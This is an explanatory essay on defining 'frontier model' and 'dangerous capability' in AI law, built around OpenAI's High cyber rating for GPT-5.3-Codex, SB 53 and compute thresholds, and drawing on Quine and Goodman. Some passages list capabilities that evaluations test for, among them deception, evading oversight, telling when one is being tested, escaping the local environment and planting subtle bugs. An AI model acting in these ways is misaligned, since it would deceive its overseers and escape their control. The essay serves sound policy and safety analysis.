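# Defining dangerous AI capabilities and frontier models by examples or benchmark tasks

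## What the categories are for and how a category can be defined

Governments and AI companies use categories such as "frontier model" and "dangerous capability" so that the strictest duties fall on the AI models that seem to need them. A frontier model is roughly one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that could contribute to severe harm if someone misused it or if nobody could control it. The usual example is helping a novice make a biological weapon. Most people in the field would accept these definitions, but they disagree about which models and abilities the two terms cover. A company needs to know this to work out whether a law applies to it.

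### One label and what hung on it

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs software. OpenAI's policy for grading its models' risks, the Preparedness Framework, has a level called "High" for cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, defines a High model as one that removes existing bottlenecks to hacking at scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of software flaws that matter in practice. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on three sets of hacking tests. OpenAI did not know whether it could automate either kind of work, but chose to treat it as High because it could not rule the possibility out.

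Because of that choice, OpenAI did not immediately open full access for outside software, which would have let customers automate the model at scale (Fortune, 2026). If a request looked like hacking, OpenAI could also reroute it to an older, weaker model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a help page for developers, says this may happen to legitimate security work and even to unrelated work, though the company expected it to affect a very small portion of traffic. If GPT-5.3-Codex falls short of High, these measures burdened users to guard against a danger that wasn't there. The opposite mistake, grading a High model as something less, would have given every paying customer an attack tool without the extra monitoring.

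The label also had legal weight. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. The group said that any model rated High in cybersecurity needed further safeguards against the model itself deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework required these safeguards only when High cyber ability comes together with long-range autonomy (the ability to work alone for extended periods), which it believed the model lacked. It also admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Fines under SB 53 can run into millions of dollars,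 and in this case they would depend on how that wording is interpreted and whether it covers GPT-5.3-Codex.

Most of SB 53's duties apply to "frontier models" and their developers, so a poor definition of the term could include or exclude the wrong companies. A commentary in Lawfare considers companies that take somebody else's model and train it a little further. If the law counts all the computing that ever went into the model, Airbnb might qualify as a frontier developer for adapting the Chinese model Qwen to customer service. If it counts only the company's own share, firms such as Cursor and Harvey could offer products at or near the frontier without being covered. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that vagueness is also a problem, because companies unsure of a law's scope may overcomply out of caution, or undercomply by accident and be punished for it.

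### Models, tests and compute

A few terms recur in all these definitions. An AI model is the trained network, and an AI system is one or more models plus the software around them. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) gives GPT-4o as an example of a model and ChatGPT running on GPT-4o as an example of a system. An evaluation is any procedure for finding out what a model can do, and a benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule. In CVE-Bench, one of the three benchmarks that OpenAI used, a model has to find and exploit real flaws in web applications inside a sealed environment. OpenAI ran 34 of its 40 challenges, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%, compared with 87% for its predecessor.

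Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, which JOLT Digest (2026) describes as one basic calculation between two numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) compares training compute to the number of times the beads would move if the whole training run were done on an abacus.

A compute threshold is a rule that places a model in a category when its training compute exceeds a stated figure. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) traces the first one in force to a US executive order of October 2023, which has since been revoked. SB 53 uses the same figure, 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. Lawmakers use compute because more of it has tended to produce more capable models, and because a developer can estimate it before training starts. *Legal Considerations*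 describes this as a proxy for a proxy, since compute stands in for capability, which in turn stands in for risk.

### Extension and intension

Logicians distinguish a general term's extension, which is the set of things it applies to, from its intension, which is the condition a thing must meet for the term to apply. For example, the extension of "bus routes that stop outside the library" might today be routes 4, 12 and 38, while its intension is the condition of having a stop there. If the bus company moves route 12 to another street, the extension loses a member, but the meaning of the phrase stays the same.

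A common way to make this exact is to treat the intension as a function from circumstances to sets. For the condition "stops outside the library", the function returns {4, 12, 38} given Monday's timetable and {4, 38} given Friday's. Anyone who knows the condition and the facts can work out the set, but the set does not determine the condition. Suppose routes 4, 12 and 38 are also the only ones with electric buses. Then "stops outside the library" and "runs on electricity" have the same extension on Monday, and a person who has seen only the list cannot tell which condition was used to make it. The extensions differ once the company opens route 51, which is electric and does not go near the library.

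AI categories behave like the bus routes, but change faster. The condition in SB 53 stays at 10^26 operations until someone amends it, but the set of models that meet it grows. Sexton, using figures from the research group Epoch AI, says that only a handful of models are believed to have passed that threshold so far, and gives a projection of 239 by 2030. With a condition such as "among the most advanced models at a given time", the number of models that qualify may stay about the same for years, while the models themselves change with every round of releases.

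### Five ways to define

A lawmaker or a company can define a category in at least five ways, and each has been tried or proposed for AI.

- A complete list (an extensional definition) names every member. Sexton names seven models, from GPT-5.5 to DeepSeek V4, as the frontier models of May 15, 2026.
- A few examples (an ostensive definition) point to some members and leave the reader to recognise the rest. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, say that it is unclear where the line for "sufficiently dangerous capabilities" runs, and offer four examples, among them evading human control through deception.
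- Comparison with a reference model sets the boundary by the measured performance of a model already known. Anderljung and colleagues consider regulating only those models that exceed the most capable ones already shown to lack dangerous capabilities.
- Success on a test (an operational definition) equates having the property with achieving a stated result. OpenAI came close to this when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for passing three thresholds.
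- A general description states the condition in words. OpenAI's sentence about removing bottlenecks to hacking at scale is one.

Compute thresholds belong with the general descriptions. "Trained with more than 10^26 operations" is a condition that any model, past or future, either meets or doesn't, and it involves no named models, examples or tasks. The main difference from OpenAI's sentence is that this condition uses a number.

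Real documents mix these methods. Sexton gives seven names alongside a general description, "the most advanced and capable AI models at a given time". If a better model had come out the following week, it would have been a frontier model by the description but not by the list. Sexton plainly intends the description to be the definition, since he remarks that the models considered frontier constantly change.

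### Fixing, illustrating and giving evidence

What that question brings out is that an example can do quite different jobs. Consider the sentence "GPT-5.3-Codex is High in cybersecurity".

Someone might use the sentence "GPT-5.3-Codex is High" to define the category. "High" would then mean "at least as capable at hacking as GPT-5.3-Codex", and the sentence could not be false. Even if GPT-5.3-Codex later turned out to be useless against any real target, it would still be High, because the category is defined by comparison with it.

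Someone else might use the sentence as an illustration. In that case, the category is already defined by bottlenecks and automated attacks, and the model helps a reader picture it. A badly chosen illustration misleads people but doesn't change the category's boundary, so the remedy is to pick a better example.

The sentence might instead be a conclusion from evidence. The category already has a definition, and the model's test results are evidence for or against the model belonging to it. In this case the sentence can be false, and new results can overturn it while the definition stays the same.

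We can tell whether an example defines a category, illustrates it, or provides evidence about a model by asking what we would change if the example didn't fit the category's description. If the example defines the category, we would revise the description. If it only illustrates the category, we could drop the example. If it is evidence, we would revise our belief about that one model.

OpenAI writes that excelling on its three benchmarks is necessary but not sufficient for a model to count as High, and it lists the benchmarks' gaps. The emulated networks, for instance, lack defenders who might notice an attack and interrupt it. The scores therefore had to be weighed with other evidence, some of which suggested the model was less capable. Irregular, a security company that tested a near-final version of GPT-5.3-Codex, found that it solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, a set of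 multi-stage attack scenarios. This failure is a reason to doubt that the model is High only because the thresholds are evidence for that category, not its definition. OpenAI's refusal to claim certainty therefore looks right.

But the same scores also largely determined which models OpenAI *treats* as High, and so which users faced the extra checks. A company can reasonably use a test to decide where to apply safeguards while it remains unsure where they are needed. Readers are therefore mistaken if they take the safeguards as proof of the danger.

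The dispute over long-range autonomy has the same structure. Nolan reports that OpenAI has no definitive way to assess this ability and relies on tests it believes can stand in for one, and on its experts' judgment. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Both sides offered evidence, but neither had a result that would define long-range autonomy.

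*Frontier AI Regulation* gives four examples of dangerous capabilities, which Anderljung and colleagues call just a few salient possibilities. In an appendix, they consider letting an expert regulator draw up a list of sufficiently dangerous capabilities and revise it over time. If that list consisted of the same four capabilities, they would define the category rather than illustrate it. The law would then not cover any other capability, however alarming, until the regulator added it.

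### What a legal definition has to do

Whether GPT-5.3-Codex meets OpenAI's description is a hard factual question, but whether the description is a good one depends on its purpose. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026), a handbook for legislators by Cavello, Garcia and others, assumes that no single definition of AI is correct and treats definitions as choices that depend on context. In the text of SB 53 archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature says it wants to track the most advanced systems while sparing smaller companies behind the frontier, and it accepts that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks too.

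Anderljung and colleagues list standards for a legal definition, most of which they credit to earlier work. The definition should not cover cases outside the rule's purpose (over-inclusion) or miss cases within it (under-inclusion). It should be precise, so that one can clearly tell whether a case falls under it, and practicable, so that deciding a case takes little effort. It should also be understandable, at least in principle, to people without expert knowledge, and flexible enough to accommodate technical progress. For frontier AI, they add that developers should be able to tell whether the rule covers a model before training it, because the rule may govern development as well as release.

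Each of these is reasonable, but no definition yet proposed meets them all. A definition can make two kinds of error. Let D be the set of models that a rule ought to reach and C the set that it does reach. Models in C but not in D are over-included, and models in D but not in C are under-included. If C consists of all models above some compute threshold, raising the threshold can only reduce over-inclusion or leave it unchanged, and can only increase under-inclusion or leave it unchanged. A threshold can eliminate both errors only if every model in D took more compute than every model outside it, and there is no reason to expect this.

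A compute threshold also tracks ability less well over time, because better algorithms get more ability out of the same compute. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous ability takes 1.6 × 10^26 operations today and that this amount halves every year. A threshold of 10^26 covers the first model to have the ability. Three years later the same ability takes 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold, so a model can have it without reaching the threshold. Anderljung and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold by a formula tied to new models' benchmark scores, much as some dollar amounts in US law are adjusted for inflation. This makes the threshold more flexible, but a developer planning a long training run may no longer know what the threshold will be when the run ends.

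Defining the category by the dangerous capability itself, without reference to compute, would match the purpose best but be hard to apply. Anderljung and colleagues concede that someone would have to assess how likely a model is to have such capabilities before knowing whether the rule applied to it, and they found no rigorous way to do so before training. The difficulty can remain after training. The maker of GPT-5.3-Codex tested the model at length and still could not say whether it met the description.

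There is a similar tradeoff between precision and understandability. Anyone can understand "automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets", but two experts may disagree about whether a given model does it. Using a pass mark on 34 web-application challenges leaves far less room for disagreement, though a layperson could hardly say what passing means.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definition of "frontier model". It asks the department to aim for definitions that allow early and simple determinations and that outsiders can verify. Outside verification is not on the list in *Frontier AI Regulation*, and it is a useful addition. Few companies have publicly disclosed that they exceeded 10^26 operations, according to a legal briefing on JD Supra, so even an exact threshold can be hard for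 outsiders to apply.

Anderljung and colleagues expected any definition to be over-inclusive. To limit this, they proposed a clear exemption for models below a threshold such as 10^26 operations, so that small and academic developers would know the definition did not apply to them. When they wrote in 2023, no broadly capable model seemed to them to have sufficiently dangerous capabilities. OpenAI now classes one model, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical, the level above High, on its developer page *Cybersecurity checks*. By OpenAI's grading, a definition that is too narrow would now leave out existing models.

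## Defining by a complete list of members

The surest way to make a definition cover an existing model is to name the model. An extensional definition names every member of the category. If the members are a, b and c, the definition is "x is a frontier model if and only if x is a, or x is b, or x is c". The "if" half includes the three named models, and the "only if" half, which people who offer lists often forget, excludes everything else. In *Definition*, a practical guide to defining terms, Hitchcock considers "A corvid is a crow or raven or jackdaw or jay or magpie". Every bird named there is a corvid, but the family has 120 species, so it is easy to leave some out. He fixes this by saying that corvids are a family of birds that includes crows, ravens, jays and magpies. This is true, but it is not a complete list, so it doesn't settle whether a nutcracker is a corvid.

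A complete list works when the members are few, rarely change, and are all known to whoever writes it. It also helps if somebody has the authority to close the list. An ornithologist who lists the corvids can be wrong, because the list reports how people use a word, whereas a treaty can stipulate what a term means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) describes a stipulative definition as one that gives a term a meaning without any commitment to match its earlier uses, so a mismatch with those uses is no objection. The United Nations Charter defines the permanent members of the Security Council this way, by naming five states, so nobody needs a theory of what qualifies a state for a seat. Even with a closed list, later governments had to decide who counted as the same member, because the Charter still names the Republic of China and the Soviet Union, while the People's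 Republic of China and Russia occupy the seats.

Frontier models are few enough to list, but they don't meet the other conditions well. Companies train models before announcing them, so an outsider can never be sure that a list is complete, and the next release may make it outdated. Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to be able to tell before training whether a rule would cover a model, and they can't tell that from a list of existing models. For a rule about particular models, such as an order to withdraw one from sale, few definitions work better than a list of names.

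### Same members, different meanings

Even if a regulator had a complete and correct list of today's frontier models, a reader couldn't tell from it which condition its compiler had used, just as a list of bus routes that all stop outside the library and run on electricity doesn't show which feature put them on the list. In the standard example, from Quine's *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), the terms "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" perhaps apply to exactly the same animals but mean different things.

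Quine contrasts this pair with "bachelor" and "unmarried man". Those two terms also apply to the same people, but most of us would say that they do so because of what the words mean. Hearts and kidneys go together because of how animals happen to be built. (Quine himself doubted that anyone could draw this distinction sharply, which was the point of his paper, but the example survives the doubt.)

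The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a definition extensionally adequate if it has no actual counterexamples, and intensionally adequate if it has no possible ones. "Creature with a heart" would be an extensionally adequate definition of "creature with a kidney", but not an intensionally adequate one, because an animal with a heart and no kidney is possible. If a biologist found such an animal, a complete list of creatures with hearts would no longer match a complete list of creatures with kidneys.

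Someone writing a law needs more than agreement in extension (two terms applying to the same things), because a law has to apply to things that turn up after it is written. Quine remarks that for most purposes, such agreement is as close to sameness of meaning as we need to care about, and that is right for a purpose like counting the animals in a zoo.

Another of Quine's arguments applies even more directly to lists. Philosophers call a statement "analytic" if it is true by virtue of meaning alone, and some had hoped to explain the term by specifying all the analytic statements of one artificial language. Quine replied that this explains only the label "analytic-for-that-language", which could just as well be "K". Anyone can pick out other classes of statements and call them M and N, and specifying the members of K doesn't explain why K, rather than M or N, is the class of *analytic* statements.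 Sexton's list of seven frontier models as of May 15, 2026 would have the same problem without the general description beside it. It would define only "frontier model as of May 15, 2026", and a reader could not use it to draw up the list for June.

Astronomers ran into this difficulty with the planets. For decades schoolchildren learned a list of nine. Then in 2005 astronomers announced the discovery of Eris, which they believed to be larger than Pluto, and nobody could tell from the list whether Eris was a tenth planet. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union had to define "planet", and Pluto did not meet the definition.

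### Most compute and most capable

"Trained with the most compute" and "most capable" mean different things but can pick out the same models. For much of 2023, GPT-4 would by most accounts have topped both lists. People writing about regulation at the time moved easily from one idea to the other. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) describes leading developers as pushing the frontier outward, typically by training at greater scale and with more efficient methods. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that regulators could start looking for potential state-of-the-art models among those trained with very large amounts of compute, though they add that better data and algorithms can also produce such models.

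Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Every earlier version of GPT had taken more than the one before. GPT-5 still outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search.

The explanation lies in how developers divide training between two phases. In pre-training, the long first phase, a model learns from a huge body of text. In post-training, developers shape how the model uses what it has learned. According to Epoch AI, most language models until recently used about a hundred times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use post-training compute much more productively, by training models to reason through problems. With these methods, a developer could cut pre-training compute roughly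 tenfold and get the same performance.

In a rough example from Epoch AI, a model needs $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training give equal performance, which cuts the total from $202 million to $22 million, a factor of about nine. A developer could spend part of the saving on more post-training and get a better model that was still cheaper to train. Epoch warns that the tenfold figure comes from limited data and varies with the benchmark.

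In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, says he believes OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

A 2023 law might have listed GPT-4 and a few of its rivals as frontier models and required officials to keep the list up to date. In September 2025, an official who thought the list was about compute would have put GPT-4.5 ahead of GPT-5, while one who thought it was about ability would have done the reverse. Both could have said they were continuing the list faithfully. Even an explicit condition could fail if its author had assumed that more capable models would always use more compute. Some of Anderljung's co-authors preferred to define frontier development as work that pushes the limits of AI capabilities, and the paper suggests making this concrete by covering models that use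 more training compute than systems already deployed. On Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-5 would not have met that condition when it was released, even though it was OpenAI's best model.

Other models show the same pattern as these two. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, although the compute in the largest training runs was growing about fivefold a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's training compute but didn't clearly beat the best models from other companies.

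All this rests on outside estimates, because OpenAI has not published the relevant figures. Epoch AI also counts only the final training run. If we include the experiments that led up to it, GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5, since projections put OpenAI's spending on research and development compute at about $9 billion in 2025, up from about $5 billion in 2024. It is also unclear whether the compute used to train a large model should count toward a smaller model trained on data the large one generated. "Trained with the most compute" therefore has several meanings, and which model ranked first in 2025 probably depends on the meaning used. Epoch expected the older pattern to return, with GPT-6 probably taking more compute than GPT-4.5. If it does, the two terms will again refer to mostly the same models, and officials will again be tempted to treat them as equivalent.

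### Lists of capabilities

The other sort of list in AI policy names kinds of ability. Shevlane and colleagues published an influential one in May 2023, in a paper arguing that developers should test general-purpose models for their potential to cause extreme harm. It has nine entries:

- cyber-offense
- deception
- persuasion and manipulation
- political strategy
- weapons acquisition
- long-horizon planning
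- AI development
- situational awareness (for example, telling whether one is in a test)
- self-proliferation (for example, escaping from the local environment and paying for computers to run on)

The list of nine dangerous capabilities is explicitly non-exhaustive, so it was not meant as an extensional definition. A legislature could turn it into one by enacting the nine entries and adding "and nothing else", but we might still not know what a dangerous capability is.

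A complete list of dangerous capabilities would be less informative than it looks, because each entry is a short description that needs its own definition. Hitchcock allows an extensional definition to list species instead of individuals, and says that this is sometimes convenient when the species are familiar. "A corvid is a crow or raven..." is informative because most people can recognise a crow. Nobody recognises cyber-offense in that way. Shevlane and colleagues explain it by what it "could include": finding vulnerabilities, writing code to exploit them, making good decisions once inside a network, skilfully evading detection, and planting subtle bugs while working as a coding assistant. These examples don't settle whether a model has the capability if it finds vulnerabilities well but gets caught every time it uses one. The words "effective", "skilfully" and "significantly" recur in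 the explanations and leave the other entries just as unclear.

The list is still useful because it breaks one very vague term into nine somewhat less vague ones and gives people who build tests an idea of where to look. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, credits Phuong and colleagues with turning Shevlane's framework into working tests for cyber ability, self-proliferation and self-reasoning. *FUSE* also states that defining "dangerous capability" requires a threat model, an account of who might do the harm and how. This seems right, because without one we can't say whether finding a vulnerability is enough to count as dangerous or whether the model also has to stay hidden. The answer depends on what the attacker needs and can't already do.

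It is also hard to infer from the nine entries what condition Shevlane and colleagues used to choose them. They say that most of the entries are offensive, meaning useful for exerting influence or threatening security, and that some would help an AI system evade human oversight. They left out generally useful abilities such as browsing the internet and understanding text, although these could contribute to both offence and evasion. Yet they included long-horizon planning, which is also very generally useful, for example to a company organising its deliveries. Someone who had only the nine names would struggle to explain why the list includes planning but leaves out understanding text.

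A list of separate abilities also doesn't show how they combine. Shevlane and colleagues expect the riskiest scenarios to involve several dangerous capabilities at once, and leave it to later research to find the worst combinations. Nine abilities make 36 pairs and 84 groups of three. A model might be fairly harmless with either of two abilities and very dangerous with both, or it might lack an ability that a human accomplice could supply. Their rule of thumb is therefore to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities together would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses the model or that it pursues harmful ends itself. They suggest that "extreme" could mean tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This general description, with its rough numbers, does more to define the danger than the list does.

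### A list that a regulator revises

A natural response is to accept that any list will be incomplete and put someone in charge of maintaining it. Anderljung and colleagues consider giving this job to an expert regulator. The regulator could revise the list as it learned from mistakes, which a fixed statute wouldn't allow. It might also need to remove entries, because an ability may become less dangerous as society's defences improve.

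They raise two objections. One is that the list could in practice be very rigid and unsuited to the pace of AI progress. US administrative procedure partly supports this objection. *Legal Considerations* explains that an agency changing a regulation must usually publish its proposal, take public comments, respond to them and issue a final rule. This takes from several months to several years, and the agency must then normally wait another 30 to 60 days before the rule applies. White House review of economically significant rules typically adds several months. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August, so a revision prompted by GPT-4.5 could easily have come after GPT-5's release. Agencies can skip steps for good cause, as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the 30-day wait for a rule on exporting advanced chips to China. Congress could also set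 deadlines or exempt the list from parts of the procedure.

The opposite worry is "regulatory creep", in which regulators define dangerous capabilities more and more broadly until they overburden AI development. Making it easier to add entries to the list reduces rigidity but makes creep more likely. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that a legislature could limit creep by stating what the regulator must consider, for instance whether a capability poses a "severe risk to public safety", judged by the scale and probability of harm that would not have happened without the system. They concede that these estimates would be extremely difficult and contentious.

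This remedy also changes the list's purpose. Once a statute states the factors, they determine whether a capability is dangerous, and the list records how the regulator has applied them so far. A company could then object that an entry doesn't belong, which would make no sense if "dangerous" only meant being on the list. This seems better than a bare list, but the legislature still has to do the hard work of defining "dangerous".

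### Unlisted chemicals

A list can also define a category by what it leaves out. The Toxic Substances Control Act restricts the manufacture of any "new chemical substance" in the United States. As *Legal Considerations* explains, the Environmental Protection Agency keeps an inventory of substances that companies make or have made in the country, and any substance missing from it is new by definition. The inventory is finite, known and under the agency's control, but the definition covers everything outside it, including compounds that nobody has yet imagined, without anyone having to describe them.

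Applied to AI, this would mean keeping a list of models that regulators understand and treating every other model as frontier. *Legal Considerations* discusses such "epistemic" definitions, which separate well-understood models from poorly understood ones. Models would leave the category as regulators became familiar with them. This fits the word "frontier", which suggests unexplored territory, better than a list of the most impressive models does. It is a poor way to define danger, because regulators can be familiar with something and know that it is harmful. The chemical inventory, for example, includes potentially dangerous substances, because being listed shows only that a substance is familiar. The definition would also need a lower limit on size or ability, because otherwise it would cover every model a student builds for homework, which no regulator will have examined.

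A chemist can usually say whether two samples are the same compound, but it is harder to say whether an updated model is still the same model. Two models are exactly the same if they have identical weights, the numbers that training produces, but any further training changes some of those numbers. An entry that covers only one exact set of weights would therefore leave out every updated version, however minor the change, while an entry that covers a product name may include too much. *Notes and updates on GPT-5* describes GPT-5 as a family of models plus a router, which picks a general model for most requests and a "thinking" one for harder ones. An entry reading "GPT-5" would leave it unclear which of these the regulator had examined, and the company could later add another model under the same name.

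### Altered drugs and fine-tuned copies

People with a strong reason to stay off a list can often do so by making small changes, as happened under US drug law. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules, largely by naming them. Underground chemists responded by slightly altering the listed molecules. Alpha-methylfentanyl, for example, is fentanyl with one small group of atoms added, and it reached the street before any schedule named it. Officials could add each new drug once they had identified it, but a chemist could then change the molecule again. In 1986 Congress passed a rule that treats a substance meant for human consumption as if it were in the strictest schedule if it is "substantially similar" to a drug in either of the two strictest. The test covers both chemical structure and effect on the nervous system.

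A developer could do the same with a list of models, by fine-tuning a listed model (training it a little further) and releasing the copy under another name. A rule covering similar models would close this gap, but a regulator writing one would have to decide what kind of similarity counts. Two models can have nearly the same weights and behave differently, for instance if one has lost the training that made it refuse harmful requests. Models that different companies trained from scratch can perform almost identically but share no weights. Comparing weights is like comparing the structures of two drugs, while comparing performance is like comparing their effects. A regulator would look mainly at weights if it were worried about copies, and mainly at performance if it were worried about harm.

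California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used compute and cost thresholds. According to *Legal Considerations*, the final version counted a fine-tuned model as a new covered model only if it came from a covered model and the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Shevlane and colleagues want developers to evaluate a model again after any update that could increase risk. They suggest measuring the change either by the extra training as a percentage of the original or by the improvement on important benchmarks.

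Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and someone else fine-tunes it with 10^24. The extra training is half of one percent of the original and a thirtieth of SB 1047's figure, so by either measure of compute, the copy is hardly a new model. But neither measure shows whether the copy is more dangerous, since the extra training could be in poetry or in hacking. The benchmark measure would be better at showing this, provided that the benchmark tested the relevant ability.

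Even a perfect rule for copies would not cover new abilities that people discover in an unaltered model. Shevlane and colleagues recall that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it performed significantly better when prompted to reason step by step. Its name and weights had not changed, so a regulator who had listed GPT-3 as well understood would have had no new version to examine.

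## Defining by pointing to a few examples

An ostensive definition is meant to cover more than the examples it points to, unlike a complete list, which covers only what its author knew about. Someone who points to two dogs and says "dog" expects a child to recognise a third. Similarly, a legislature that pointed to one alarming model as an example of danger would hope that companies and courts could recognise others. If that worked, its definition would cover models nobody has trained yet and abilities nobody has noticed.

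The argument against such definitions is that examples alone don't settle whether a term applies to a new case. Any finite set of examples belongs to indefinitely many classes, and we can't tell from the examples which class the speaker means. Any new case will belong to some of these classes but not others.

Suppose that only ten models exist and a regulator points to three of them as examples. A class that includes those three can include or leave out each of the other seven, so there are 2^7 = 128 such classes, and each of the seven models belongs to exactly half of them. If the regulator also gives two of the seven as counterexamples, 2^5 = 32 classes remain, and each of the five undecided models still belongs to exactly half. To get down to one class, the regulator has to classify all ten models, which means writing a complete list.

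One could fairly object that nobody would ever mean most of these classes. One of them, for instance, contains the three examples plus any model whose name has an even number of letters. The argument would be of little interest if it failed once we excluded such classes.

### Nuts, rabbits and emeralds

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines somebody defining the number two by pointing to two nuts and saying "That is called 'two'". He calls this definition perfectly exact, but a listener who doesn't know what sort of thing the speaker wants to name may think that "two" is the name of this group of nuts. If the speaker wants to name the group, the listener may make the opposite mistake and think the word is a number. A listener could even take a person's name for the name of a colour or a point of the compass.

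Even if the speaker has one aspect of the nuts in mind, that does not determine how the listener will use the word. Wittgenstein asks us to point to a piece of paper, then to its shape, then to its colour, then to its number, and to notice how we did it. People sometimes trace an outline with a finger or screw up their eyes, but no single action or feeling always goes with meaning the shape. Even if a speaker always had the same experience when defining "circle", and the listener shared it, the listener could still use the word differently afterwards. What the listener later picks out when asked for a circle shows how he understood the definition. A legislator's private idea of what made an example alarming is therefore not much use to a company that has only the example.

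In Quine's thought experiment, a linguist is studying a language that nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, and a speaker of the language says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit" and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions. The speaker agrees when there is a rabbit and disagrees when there isn't. But the word might instead apply to undetached parts of rabbits, or to brief stages in a rabbit's life. These are present whenever a rabbit is, so the speaker would give the same answers, and anyone who points to a rabbit points to them too. Asking whether this is the same gavagai as that one wouldn't settle the meaning, because the linguist would first need to know which of the speaker's words means "same", and could keep any of the guesses by adjusting the translation of that word.

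This problem goes further than the one with the nuts. Pointing to two chairs and then two shoes would soon show what "two" means, but pointing to any number of rabbits would not settle what "gavagai" means. The problem probably matters less for a law. Williams (2008), in *Gavagai again*, summarises Quine as claiming that the rival translations make no significant difference to which sentences we count as true. A company has no reason to care which of two readings of a statute is right if both lead to the same verdict in every case.

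When a rule counts things, the result depends on which reading it uses. Whenever an AI model breaks into a program, the break-in demonstrates the ability of a trained network, of a system made of that network plus its tools, and of one particular version of a product. If a law required a safety report for each dangerous model, its author would have to say which of these three a company should count. Unlike a rabbit and its undetached parts, the network and the system can also be separated, because somebody else can run the same network with better tools.

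Defining by examples has a lot in common with predicting from known cases, which Nelson Goodman discussed in *The New Riddle of Induction* (1955). If one piece of copper conducts electricity, we have some reason to think that other pieces do, but if one man in a room is a third son, we have no reason to think that the other men are too. Both inferences go from one member of a class to the rest, so their form doesn't show us which to trust.

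Goodman then introduces the word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain time t if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. If t is midnight tonight, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same stones are equally good examples of both words. But an emerald first examined tomorrow will be grue only if it is blue.

Goodman argues that "grue" can't be badly behaved just because its definition mentions a time, which is most people's first objection to it. He introduces a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise", so for that person "green" is the word with a time in its definition. Goodman still agrees that "green" is the well-behaved word of the two. The essay is a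 chapter of his book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, and in the next chapter he proposes a different test, which favours words that people have often used in past predictions, as they have used "green".

He also concedes that we manage without such a test in daily life and in science. Nobody would think that a regulator who pointed to green things meant grue. Still, classes that change at a date are quite common in law. In many countries, a car without seat belts is legal only if it was built before a certain year, and nobody could work out that rule by looking at old cars.

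### One hack and five readings

The argument doesn't need silly classes. A worried legislator might well write that a dangerous capability is the sort of thing this model showed when it found and exploited an unknown flaw in a widely used program. Say that the program was a web browser, and that the model worked alone and took one night. At least five features of this imagined event could be what made it alarming:

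- The model found a flaw that nobody knew about.
- It exploited a flaw, by writing an attack that worked.
- It worked unaided.
- It was fast.
- The target was a program that a great many people use.

A reader could take any one of these five features, or any combination of them, as what "the sort of thing" requires. That gives 2^5 − 1 = 31 possible readings, excluding the one that requires nothing. A later model that matched the original in all five respects would count as dangerous on every reading, but a model that matched it in only some respects would count as dangerous on some readings and not others.

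| Later model | Finds unknown flaws | Exploits flaws | Unaided | Fast | Widely used target | Readings that cover it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds browser flaws alone overnight but can't exploit them | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | 15 of 31 |
| Writes browser attacks alone overnight, using flaws that other people have published | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | 15 of 31 |
| Finds and exploits a browser flaw in three weeks, with an expert steering it | yes | yes | no | no | yes | 7 of 31 |
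| Finds and exploits a flaw alone overnight in a tennis club's booking software | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | 15 of 31 |

All of these models are plausible, and sensible people could disagree about each. The browser's maker would welcome a model that only finds flaws, because it could use the model to fix them before anyone attacked. A model that only works from published flaws could still do harm, because many people put off installing updates. Whether the need for an expert's help matters depends on who the legislator was worried about. A model that needs three weeks of expert steering is fairly reassuring if the worry was amateurs, but not at all reassuring if it was a foreign intelligence service, which has plenty of experts.

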